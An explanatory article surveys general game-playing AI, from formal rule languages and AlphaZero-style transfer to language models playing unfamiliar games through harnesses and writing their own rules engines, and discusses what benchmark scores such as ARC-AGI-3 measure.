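The arrow means "if", and a word with a question mark can stand for any player or square. Under the first rule, a player may mark a square if the square is empty and it is that player's turn. The second ends the game if a player has a line. Further rules define a line, update the board after each move and set the score. The rules of chess take about four pages when written this way.

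Only a few words, such as "legal" and "terminal", have a fixed meaning. In *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games*, Hinrichs and Forbus (2011) mention experiments that scrambled the rest, so that "xyblurp" might mean "pickup" or "hammer". A program therefore can't rely on having seen the word "king" before.

At Stanford's annual competition, programs had five or ten minutes to study a new game and then one minute for each move. The early ones tried to keep as many moves open as possible and leave the opponent few, a rule of thumb that makes sense in many games. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) describes how ClunePlayer, the first winner, used the rules to build a simplified model of the game and derive an evaluation function from it. People could still beat the programs at the 2005 event, but IEEE Spectrum reported about ten years later that they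 had not done so since.

CadiaPlayer won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo simulation, which needs a game's rules but no advice on how to play. Plaat finds it curious that the method came from research on a single game, Go.

The language was awkward. Sacré notes that each game's description had to define its own board and even its own arithmetic, and that changing the size of a board could mean rewriting much of the description. Programs also processed the logic slowly. Stanford held its last competition in 2016, and most research has since moved to Ludii, which describes games with larger building blocks. Ludii's first competition took place in 2022.

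### Two kinds of generality

In his 2020 textbook, Plaat considers AlphaZero less general because people design its input and output layers by hand for each game, whereas general game players generate what they need from the rules. He adds that general game players are far weaker than AlphaZero, and that the games they play are usually much simpler than chess or Go.

The comparison is fair, but it overstates how independent general game players are. Someone still has to translate each game's rules into formal logic, which is much the same job as writing a rules engine. But one translation works for every program that can read the language, so nobody has to design a separate encoding for each program.

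Researchers have since combined the two approaches. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (2021) describes connecting Ludii to Polygames, a program that trains networks the way AlphaZero does. Ludii converts any of its games into input and output planes by a fixed scheme, so nobody has to encode each game by hand. The networks still need training, which takes far longer than ten minutes.

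*Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)* (2023) describes a way to shorten the training. The network estimates who is winning but doesn't suggest moves, and it learns from games played by ordinary Monte Carlo search instead of from self-play. It also uses attention layers in place of AlphaZero's convolutions, and these layers don't assume that the game is played on a grid.

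### One group of settings for many Atari games

DeepMind's DQN, published in its best-known form in 2015, learned 49 Atari games with one network design and one group of settings. The console made this much easier. Every Atari game appears on the same screen and uses the same joystick, so DeepMind could use one encoding for all of them. The network receives the last four frames and outputs a number for each joystick action, which estimates how many points the player will go on to score after taking it. Training moves that estimate towards

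reward + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen).

DeepMind set γ to 0.99, so later points count slightly less. If an action earns one point and the highest estimate for the next screen is 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95.

DQN reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. DQN used the same learning method for all 49 games but trained a separate network for each, so no single network learned to play more than one.

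Scores vary widely between games, so DeepMind capped every reward at 1 to use the same settings for all of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. With the cap, the network got the same reward for either, so it could not learn from its rewards that a ghost was worth more.

DreamerV3, a later learning method, compresses large numbers instead of cutting them off. It replaces a number x with

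sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

This turns a reward of 1 into 0.7 and a reward of 10,000 into 9.2, so the bigger reward stays bigger. Luo and colleagues report that DreamerV3's developers used one configuration for more than 150 tasks. The developers, too, trained a separate network for each task.

### Learning the rules instead of receiving them

AlphaZero's search calls the rules engine for every move it considers. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, looks ahead with three learned functions instead:

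s = h(position)

(r, s′) = g(s, move)

(p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns the real position into a list of numbers, s. The function g takes s and a possible move and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next list, s′. The function f takes any such list and predicts which moves are promising, p, and how the game will turn out, v. The search can apply g repeatedly to look many moves ahead without using the game's rules.

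Training does not require s to resemble a board. DeepMind adjusted all three functions together to make their predictions of rewards, results and good moves more accurate, so s didn't have to include details that didn't improve those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and learned 57 Atari games, for which nobody had written rules that a search could use.

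This saves less work than it seems to. MuZero still has to play real games during training, so a rules engine has to apply the moves and determine who won. The engine also lists the legal moves in the position where each search begins. People still had to design MuZero's encoding for each board game. An engineer moving it from noughts and crosses to Connect Four would have to write most of the same functions as before.

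Learning a model helps most when a game's code has no function for trying out a move before making it, as in some video games. DreamerV3 also learns a model, which it uses to generate imaginary sequences of play. It trains a second network on these sequences to choose actions, then plays with that network without searching before each action. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft this way, without any human examples.

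### One network for many games

DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of weights to play Atari games, control a robot arm and hold simple conversations. It learned mainly by imitating recordings of other systems, many of them specialists in one task. Later that year, Google researchers introduced Multi-Game Decision Transformers, which also learned from recordings and played 41 Atari games with one network.

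A *decision transformer* predicts the next action from recent screens, recent actions and a requested score. Requesting a high score makes it choose actions like those in the better recordings. Luo and colleagues point out that this selects behaviour already in the data and can't supply strategies that nobody recorded. Google's team also tested the network on five games left out of its original training, but only after training it further on each one. This measures how quickly the network learns a new game, not whether it can play one straight away.

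Newer systems take the picture on the screen as input and use the same controls as people. SIMA 2 from Google DeepMind, Game-TARS from ByteDance and NitroGen from Nvidia each use one network to play a variety of commercial games. SIMA 2 follows instructions in ordinary language, while NitroGen takes no instructions and chooses actions from what has just appeared on the screen. None of them needs an engineer to design a new encoding for each game, because each game already has pictures and controls made for human players.

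Skills don't necessarily carry over between games that share an interface. Luo and colleagues summarise experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who compared 120 combinations of network size, amount of training data and variety of game worlds. Early training improved play in nearly all worlds, including unfamiliar ones, but later training helped only in the training worlds and similar ones. Adding more varied worlds improved play in related worlds but did little for very different ones. The networks therefore seem to have first learned things that apply everywhere, such as how the mouse turns the view, and then things specific to particular worlds.

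### What happens in games left out of training

A *held-out* test uses material that the researchers kept out of training. This may be a new level, a new task or a whole new game, and the difference is easy to miss if you read only the headline score.

Gamer, a network for commercial games, was tested on new tasks in a familiar game. It learned from about 2,400 hours of recorded play, including Honkai: Star Rail, a role-playing game. It then trained further in that game, using human-labelled examples and rewards for progress that the software could verify. Luo and colleagues report that, between the first and last stages of training, its success rate at reaching milestones rose from 34.4 to 80.0 per cent in one side quest and from 47.9 to 83.6 per cent in another, both absent from training. These are large gains, but the network already had plenty of practice with the game's controls and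 characters.

Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate handwritten programs that played two or three browser games, then tested it on two other games. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one new game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the best alternatives managed 19 and 12. Its advantage was less consistent on a second, harder task, which every system failed every time because the target could not be reached within the 100 steps allowed. The network got much further than the best alternative in Doodle Jump, at 39.4 per cent against 24.3, but slightly less far in GeoDash, at 58.0 against 59.6.

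Game2Player addresses the shortage of training games by making more. One program adapts existing web games into new practice environments, and other programs try to play them. This produced 568 environments and 307 hours of recorded play, which raised a network's progress on GameWorld, an independent benchmark, from 30.0 to 53.1 per cent.

Another method, REGENT, gives a trained network examples of someone playing the new game. During play, REGENT looks up the examples most like the current situation and combines them with the network's own choice, without changing any weights. People still have to supply the examples and specify the network's inputs and available actions. Luo and colleagues warn that similar-looking situations may need different actions if a rule or objective has changed.

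A network that succeeds in a new video game may be relying on familiar skills, such as finding a path or picking up an object, so its success doesn't show that it can work out unfamiliar rules. A new adventure game with the usual camera and controls may be closer to the network's training than a game it already plays with one small rule changed, as results from the altered Atari games suggested.

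### Moving trained networks between board games

Board games allow a more controlled test, because researchers can train a network on one game and then try it on another. Soemers, Mella and colleagues did this with games from Ludii in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). Their networks, like KataGo's, worked on boards of different sizes, but the researchers still had to match each input and output of the old game with one in the new.

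Some inputs were simple to match, such as the plane that records whose turn it is. Their software matched each piece to the one with the same name in the other game or, if there was none, to the piece with the most similar rules. It then copied the matching weights. If the network was to play immediately, the software set the weights for any unmatched input to zero, much as OpenAI did when it added inputs to its Dota network.

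They trained every network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Each transferred network then played 300 games against one trained on the new game. Afterwards, they trained the transferred network for another 20 hours on the new game and repeated the match. Some of their results, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Trained on | Moved to | Win rate before retraining | Win rate after retraining |
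|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 × 9 | Hex, 19 × 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Hex, 9 × 9 | 0% | 48% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Hasami Shogi | Shogi | 53% | 89% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

A network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, scored 97 per cent at the full game against a network trained on shogi itself. That opponent was probably very weak, because 20 hours of training was too little to learn shogi. Even a network trained on Hasami Shogi won about half its games against it, though Hasami Shogi shares little with shogi except the board. Each side has only one kind of piece, and there is no king to capture.

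The results on larger Hex boards have a similar problem. Games on a big board take longer, so the network trained on 19 × 19 completed fewer rounds of training in 20 hours. An engineer with limited computing power can still use the result by training on a small board before moving to the big one.

Misère Hex reverses the aim of Hex, so a player who connects two sides of the board loses. The Hex network lost every game of Misère Hex, as one would expect if it kept trying to connect. After retraining, it won 98 per cent of its games. Its knowledge of connections presumably still helped once it had learned to avoid them.

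Transfer also helped between games about making lines. Gomoku players try to get five stones in a row, while Connect6 players try to get six and place two stones per turn. When Soemers and colleagues made the competing networks the same size, the retrained Gomoku network still won 93 per cent of its Connect6 games. Matching the network sizes reduced the retrained Minishogi network's win rate at shogi from 87 to 65 per cent.

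These gains call for some caution because the retrained networks had 40 hours of training in total, while their opponents had only 20. The wins therefore can't show that practice on another game helped more than 20 extra hours on the target game would have. They do suggest that an already trained network can be worth reusing.

Losses are more telling, since the losing network had twice as much training. The network trained on 13 × 13 Diagonal Hex lost every game of ordinary Hex, even after retraining. Only diagonal connections count in Diagonal Hex, so what it had learned there may have been worse than no earlier training at all. Soemers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which are impossible in Hex, so the network's estimates of the result may have been badly off.

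Transfer didn't always do harm, even between these two games. A network trained on 9 × 9 Diagonal Hex won every game of 13 × 13 Hex after retraining. It is therefore hard to predict from the rules alone whether transfer will help. The 2023 journal version, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, presents the method as a simple baseline for others to improve on.

### Transfer by analogy

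Hinrichs and Forbus at Northwestern University had tried a very different approach ten years earlier. Their system stored what it learned as an explicit plan, such as "get the weapon, kill the snake, take the amulet, go to the exit", and looked for a similar plan in the next game.

The researchers first tested the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. The system had to choose where a city should farm, mine or fish, and it reused its experience from one city in another. This improved its first attempt at the new city by 36 per cent, but only after the researchers had it store bad decisions as well as good ones. The advantage soon faded because the task was easy enough to learn from scratch.

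The harder tests used the Game Description Language and three families of small games. In Escape, an explorer builds bridges and rafts to reach an exit. In Wargame, a soldier finds weapons and shoots enemies in a maze. In Micro-Rogue, a hero enters a dungeon to fetch an amulet. The system learned partly through deliberate experiments, such as walking up to a snake to find out what it does. Doing so always kills the character, but the system needs only one attempt to learn this.

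Because each game used different names, the system matched actions and objects by their roles. If reading a scroll improved the hero's health in one game and drinking a potion did so in another, it could match "read" with "drink" and "scroll" with "potion". It then translated the old plan into the new game's terms and dropped any steps that failed.

An outside evaluator supplied the final games only after Hinrichs and Forbus had stopped changing the system. It learned each target game once from scratch and once after learning a related game, and they measured the benefit as

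100 × (area under the learning curve with transfer − area without) / area of the whole chart.

If a system scored the maximum from the start with transfer, and its score without transfer rose steadily from zero to the maximum, the benefit would be 100 × (1 − ½) = 50. A negative number would mean learning the earlier game had hurt performance on the new one. The average over 34 scenarios was 27.38, a clear gain. Transfer worked especially well when two games had the same structure but different names.

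Analogy worked much less well between different families of games. In a hand check of the matches, one of the two matching techniques was right 75 per cent of the time overall but only 24 per cent of the time across families. Yet the test is weak evidence of how far analogy can reach, because the system had mastered only one of the eight earlier games and so had no winning plan to transfer from the other seven. One of those games contained a "fireball" scroll meant to resemble a grenade. The system never learned to use the scroll, because Hinrichs and Forbus had not given the system experiments for learning about limits in time and distance.

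## Do language models remove the need for game-specific engineering?

Hinrichs and Forbus's system had to learn by experiment what a snake does, but a *language model* starts with some relevant information. It is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, and then train further to follow instructions. The writing includes rulebooks, strategy guides and adventure stories, so the model can predict that walking up to a snake is dangerous before a snake has killed its character.

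A language model can also read the rules of a new game in plain English. Someone who wants an opponent at Connect Four can paste in the rules, type out the board and ask for a move, without designing an encoding or training a network. The same model can answer questions about poker or cooking with no change to its weights. This seems to remove nearly all the work of adapting a noughts and crosses program to Connect Four.

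### What a harness does

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It can't press a key, and its weights don't change while it plays. To play a whole game it needs a *harness*, the software that connects it to the game. For Connect Four, a simple harness repeats four steps:

1. Turn the board into text and send it to the model with the rules.
2. Find the move in the model's reply, such as "column 4".
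3. Use a rules engine to check the move, apply it and get the opponent's reply.
4. Add both moves to a record of the game and start again.

Someone still has to write a rules engine, unless the game already exists as software. The harness also supplies the model's only record of the game so far, which at each turn might be every earlier move, a summary, or notes the model wrote on previous turns. Some harnesses add tools, such as a route planner or a place to run code.

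A harness can serve a hundred games or contain a lot of knowledge about one. If an engineer writes code that reads the map in a Pokémon game and plans routes across it, the language model has fewer hard decisions to make, but the code is useless for chess.

### The argument that the engineering is still there

The computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that AI still struggles to play unfamiliar video games. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of their argument from Togelius's university, NYU Tandon, covers three approaches. Trial-and-error training produces players that can fail after small changes to a game, as the altered Atari games showed. Search is more general, but it needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games. When they do well at famous ones, they often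 rely on elaborate software that people wrote for that game, and their performance drops sharply without it.

Togelius and colleagues attribute the weakness to training data, which consists of text rather than sequences of game states and actions. They propose a demanding standard for a general player, which is to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without massive simulation or earlier exposure to the game.

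In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known puzzle game with a hand-built harness, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The strategies in the harness did not carry over to the new game.

The argument contains two claims that need separate evidence: that language models play unfamiliar games badly, and that human engineering explains much of their success at familiar ones.

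### Following the rules

A language model could fail at a new game because it can't follow the rules, or because it follows them but plays badly. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested rule-following by itself. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in the Game Description Language, the formal logic that general game players read. In the simplest task, a model received a position and the players' moves and had to list every fact about the next position. A simulator checked the answers.

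Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 95.6 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed 83.6 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B 80.6 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only 31.3 per cent. Listing the legal moves was harder. These averages may overstate or understate the models' ability, because Świechowski and colleagues used early results on the same kind of task to help choose the 35 games from a pool of 86.

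Even 95.6 per cent accuracy is a problem over a long game. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, Gemini 2.5 Pro would complete 20 steps without a mistake about 41 per cent of the time (0.956²⁰ ≈ 0.41). The models became less accurate as the number of steps grew, whereas a correct rules engine is as reliable on the hundredth move as on the first.

### Playing the game

In Zork I, a text adventure, the player explores an underground empire by typing commands such as "go north". In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) ran 40 games with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models got less than 10 per cent of the way through. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of the 350 points. In half the games, the models had detailed guidance from the original manual, but it made no difference.

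The harness sent each model the full conversation, but ChatGPT kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through a maze, then had no light when it reached a dark area. Gerrits didn't test people, and each run ended when the character died, so it's hard to say how bad these scores are by human standards. But if the manual didn't help, the models' low scores probably weren't due to ignorance of the rules.

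*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 118 simple arcade-style games. Togelius is one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check on his argument. The harness gives the model the screen drawn in text characters, the rules in English, the available actions and the position of the player's character, but nothing about earlier moves. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini won about 10 per cent of its attempts and never beat 477 of 540 levels.

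The researchers then tried nine models on six of the games, with 25 attempts at each. For comparison, they ran older programs, including olets, a search program that had won an international competition for general video-game players. The table gives some of the win rates in per cent, with an average for each row.

| Player | Aliens | Boulder-dash | Escape | Sokoban, generated levels | Sokoban, human-designed levels | Zelda | Average |
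|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 68 | 4 | 76 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 52 | 0 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 64 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 28 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| olets (search) | 100 | 56 | 68 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 54 |
| PPO (trial-and-error training) | 64 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

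Li and colleagues conclude that the search programs did best overall. This is true of them as a group, but Gemini 3 Flash had the same average as olets, even though it had no simulator to try out moves in. No language model won a single game of Boulderdash, which combines large levels, fast enemies and boulders that can trap a careless player. Giving the models up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of history didn't help significantly.

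In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 100 small games adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and Steam. Each of the 106 participants played ten games for two minutes each. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games through a harness that paused the game every second so the model could choose its next actions. The harness also gave the model recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes. The best model scored 8.5 per cent of the human median and took at least 12 times as long.

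The 8.5 per cent is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down a lot. Ying and colleagues set the median human score for each game at 100 and the lowest possible score at 1. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games and reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human level on most of the others. A model with roughly that pattern, scoring 1 on 35 per cent of the games and 27 on the rest, would have a geometric mean of about 8.5. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game worked.

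These tests support the claim that language models available up to early 2026 were poor at unfamiliar games. The models seem to struggle less with understanding the rules than with learning from what has already happened and planning what to do next. Saving a record of the game was not enough, because the models playing Zork had one and often failed to use it.

### Games with no instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder kind of test, made up of 135 small, turn-based puzzle games with unexplained rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, the model is told, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It has to find out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. People who had never seen the games solved all of them.

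The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs:

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The Decoder explains that the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent for the level. A model that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human would score about 63 per cent overall. OpenAI estimates that even the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games.

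At release, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The highest score was 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. ARC Prize obtained these figures with its Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies.

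Part of the improvement may come from practice with this style of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that familiarity with a genre still matters, as it did for the networks that play commercial video games. Practice probably doesn't explain everything, since a model that has learned to solve new puzzles of a certain kind has still learned something general.

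### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher, 99.9 per cent, with a harness called the Provider Adapter. The model and games were the same, but this harness saves more of what the model has already worked out.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had described the problem in July, about five weeks before OpenAI launched Astra. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action, and the official harness discarded it after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

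OpenAI ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and using *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. With these two changes, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Provider Adapter does the same for Astra, while the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

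| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

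TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. If the "none" setting leaves little private reasoning to save, most of the adapter's benefit at that setting must come from how it handles the rest of the history.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the record score to "heavy prompt optimization" rather than general intelligence. That doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which preserves reasoning and shortens long conversations. Neither feature contains information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a July response in which ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark"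 but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore shows that a score measures a model together with its harness. It is not evidence that engineers solved the puzzles for Astra, as they partly did in the Duke example. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the figures came from different harnesses. Other models might gain as much from a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with it, compared with the official 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, so the claim needs an outside check.

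People disagree about which harness is the fairer test. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. But a person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and it seems odd to call that memory outside help. The disagreement may matter less with time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. It began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

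### How much of the argument survives

Togelius and colleagues' first claim no longer holds for short puzzle games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The number of actions measures how much experience of the game it needed, but not how much computing. On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100 per cent. That would be an improvement of a tenth of a point since September if the model used the Provider Adapter, but a much larger one if it used the Standard harness.

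The games are still easier to learn from than most. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. They are also turn-based, so they don't test the speed and timing that Boulderdash requires. The language models that did badly on the other benchmarks were older than Astra, which might do far better on them, but we can't infer how much better from its puzzle scores.

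Language models show a few signs of progress in longer games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only the picture on the screen. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed the same model beating a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card-based adventure released after the model's training data ended. These are individual demonstrations, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a popular game. Neither comes close to the proposed standard of learning any new game in tens of hours, but they weaken the claim that success depends on game-specific harnesses.

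### Asking the model for a rules engine

Togelius and colleagues make an exception for programming. They compare it to a game with clear rules, well-defined goals and quick feedback from testing, and they think AI has effectively mastered it. If they are right, a language model may be more useful for writing a game-playing program than for choosing its moves.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tried this at Google DeepMind. A *code world model* is a rules engine that a language model writes for itself. For a game in which nothing is hidden, the method has five steps:

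1. The system plays a few complete games with random moves. It records each position, the legal moves, what happened next and the reward.
2. The language model reads these records and a plain-English description of the rules. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, handle chance events such as dice rolls, and give the final score.
3. Other software turns the records into tests. For every recorded move, the new code has to predict the same next position, legal moves and reward.
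4. If a test fails, the language model receives the error report and revises the code. This continues until every test passes or the budget runs out.
5. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero uses, plays the game with the finished code.

Suppose the model's first draft of a Connect Four function leaves each disc at the top of its column. The recorded games show discs at the bottom, so the test fails and the model corrects the function. The engineer checks her rules engine in much the same way, but here nobody has to write the tests. Like hers, these tests can miss errors. Random games rarely include unusual events, such as castling in chess, so code can pass every test and still get a rule wrong.

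The search also needs a way to judge unfinished games. The language model writes several evaluation functions, and a tournament among them picks the best. The records don't include the true value of a position, so the model can't correct these functions the way it corrects the rules.

Games with hidden information need another piece of code. In a card game, the language model writes a function that uses what one player has seen to guess a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The rules code then replays this history. If the replay doesn't match what the player saw, the guess was impossible and the function fails the test. This test works even if the system never has access to the hidden cards, a setting Lehrach and colleagues call "closed deck".

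Passing it means a guess is possible but may not be likely. When it guesses, the method also assumes that other players choose among their legal moves at random. It therefore ignores what a large bet in poker reveals, which ReBeL's public belief states take into account.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the code-and-search player on ten games, five of which had hidden information. They invented four of the ten so that no description of those games could have appeared in the model's training data. In nine of the ten games, the code-and-search player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly.

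This is good evidence that writing the rules as code and searching works better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves. It fits the earlier test, in which the model made a mistake in about one position in 23 when it worked out the next position itself. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is not a strong opponent by the standards of specialist programs, and by late 2026 it was no longer a leading language model. The experiment doesn't show how a code world model would fare against AlphaZero, or against a newer language model choosing its own moves.

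### Coding agents that build the player

Lehrach and colleagues still supplied the search, but *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the search as well. The search is general C++ code that selects which lines of play to explore and combines the results. The model also writes code specific to each game, based on its rules. This code suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning and what hidden events have occurred. The system improves both parts together over many games and aims to find a search that needs no adjustment for a new game.

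A *coding agent* is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), such an agent writes whole video games from short descriptions, along with tasks, tests of whether a player has completed them, and a scripted expert that plays. Each game must pass five checks, and the agent gets up to three rounds of repairs before the system discards a game that fails. The scripted experts are narrow programs, but their purpose is to produce examples for training a more general network that plays from the screen image.

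GPT-6 Astra has built such programs while playing. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for predicting the guards' patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened. In more complicated games, it wrote small libraries of code that were useful only for the game being played. The human testers could not run code, so these results do not fairly compare Astra with people.

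### Who does the engineering now?

Most of these systems still need game-specific work, but language models do more of it. The table compares three ways of getting a program to play a new board game.

| Job | AlphaZero-style program | Language model choosing moves | Code world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules engine | Engineer writes it | Harness needs one to run the game | Language model writes it, but needs a working game to learn from |
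| Encoding | Engineer designs it for each game | Harness turns the game into text or pictures | Language model writes it within a standard format |
| Evaluation function | Learned through self-play | No separate function | Language model writes several and a tournament picks one |
| Search | Same code for every game | No separate search | Same code for every game |
| Training for the new game | Yes | No | No |

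In each case, people still choose the game, connect the system to it and decide how to judge the result. Luo and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that broad training lets models work with more kinds of game "without removing game-specific structure". Language models reduce engineering work most for games that already exist as software and can wait for the model to reply.

Using a language model also changes the costs, because a model that chooses its own moves has to run every turn. In the GVGAI-LLM tests, a reasoning model used about 8,000 tokens per step, so a game of 500 steps would take four million. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, which would be $139 per game even if the test had used all 135 games. A human tester earned less than $18 per game, including the completion bonus. Prices do fall quickly, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra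 and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 per cent less per token than GPT-6 Astra.

With a code world model, most of that work happens at the start. Once the language model has written the game's rules and evaluation function, ordinary search can play any number of matches without using the language model again. Someone still has to check that the rules are right, because an error would affect every match.

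None of this yet replaces self-play training, the most expensive part of building a world-class player. A coding agent could probably write the nine functions that an AlphaZero-style program needs for a new board game, saving an engineer a few days. But reaching AlphaZero's level of play by its method in a game as hard as shogi would still take about 60,000 TPU-hours of self-play.

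## Does a program that plays to win want to win?

People who watch a strong chess program often say that it wants the centre or is trying to trap a bishop. Describing it this way helps them guess its next move, but doesn't settle whether the program literally wants anything. The question is hard partly because people use "goal" to mean several different things.

### Four things people call a goal

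The *reward*, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, determines how training changes a network's weights. It has no role once training stops, so AlphaZero's finished network receives no reward when it wins a match.

The *search score* is the number a search compares when it chooses between moves. Deep Blue had one, although its makers set most of the values behind it by hand instead of training the program on a reward.

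A *goal shown in behaviour* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything. An observer can test for such a goal by blocking the system's usual route to the outcome and seeing whether it finds another.

Many philosophers start from an account of action in which a *desire* is a state that combines with beliefs to move an agent to act. Someone who wants coffee and believes the café is open will walk to the café. If she learns that it has closed, the same desire will lead her to make coffee in her kitchen.

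A system can have some of these without the others. The handwritten noughts-and-crosses program has a search score and behaves as if it aims to win, but it never had a reward. A trained network that picks moves without searching has no search score but may still play to win.

### The same code, playing to lose

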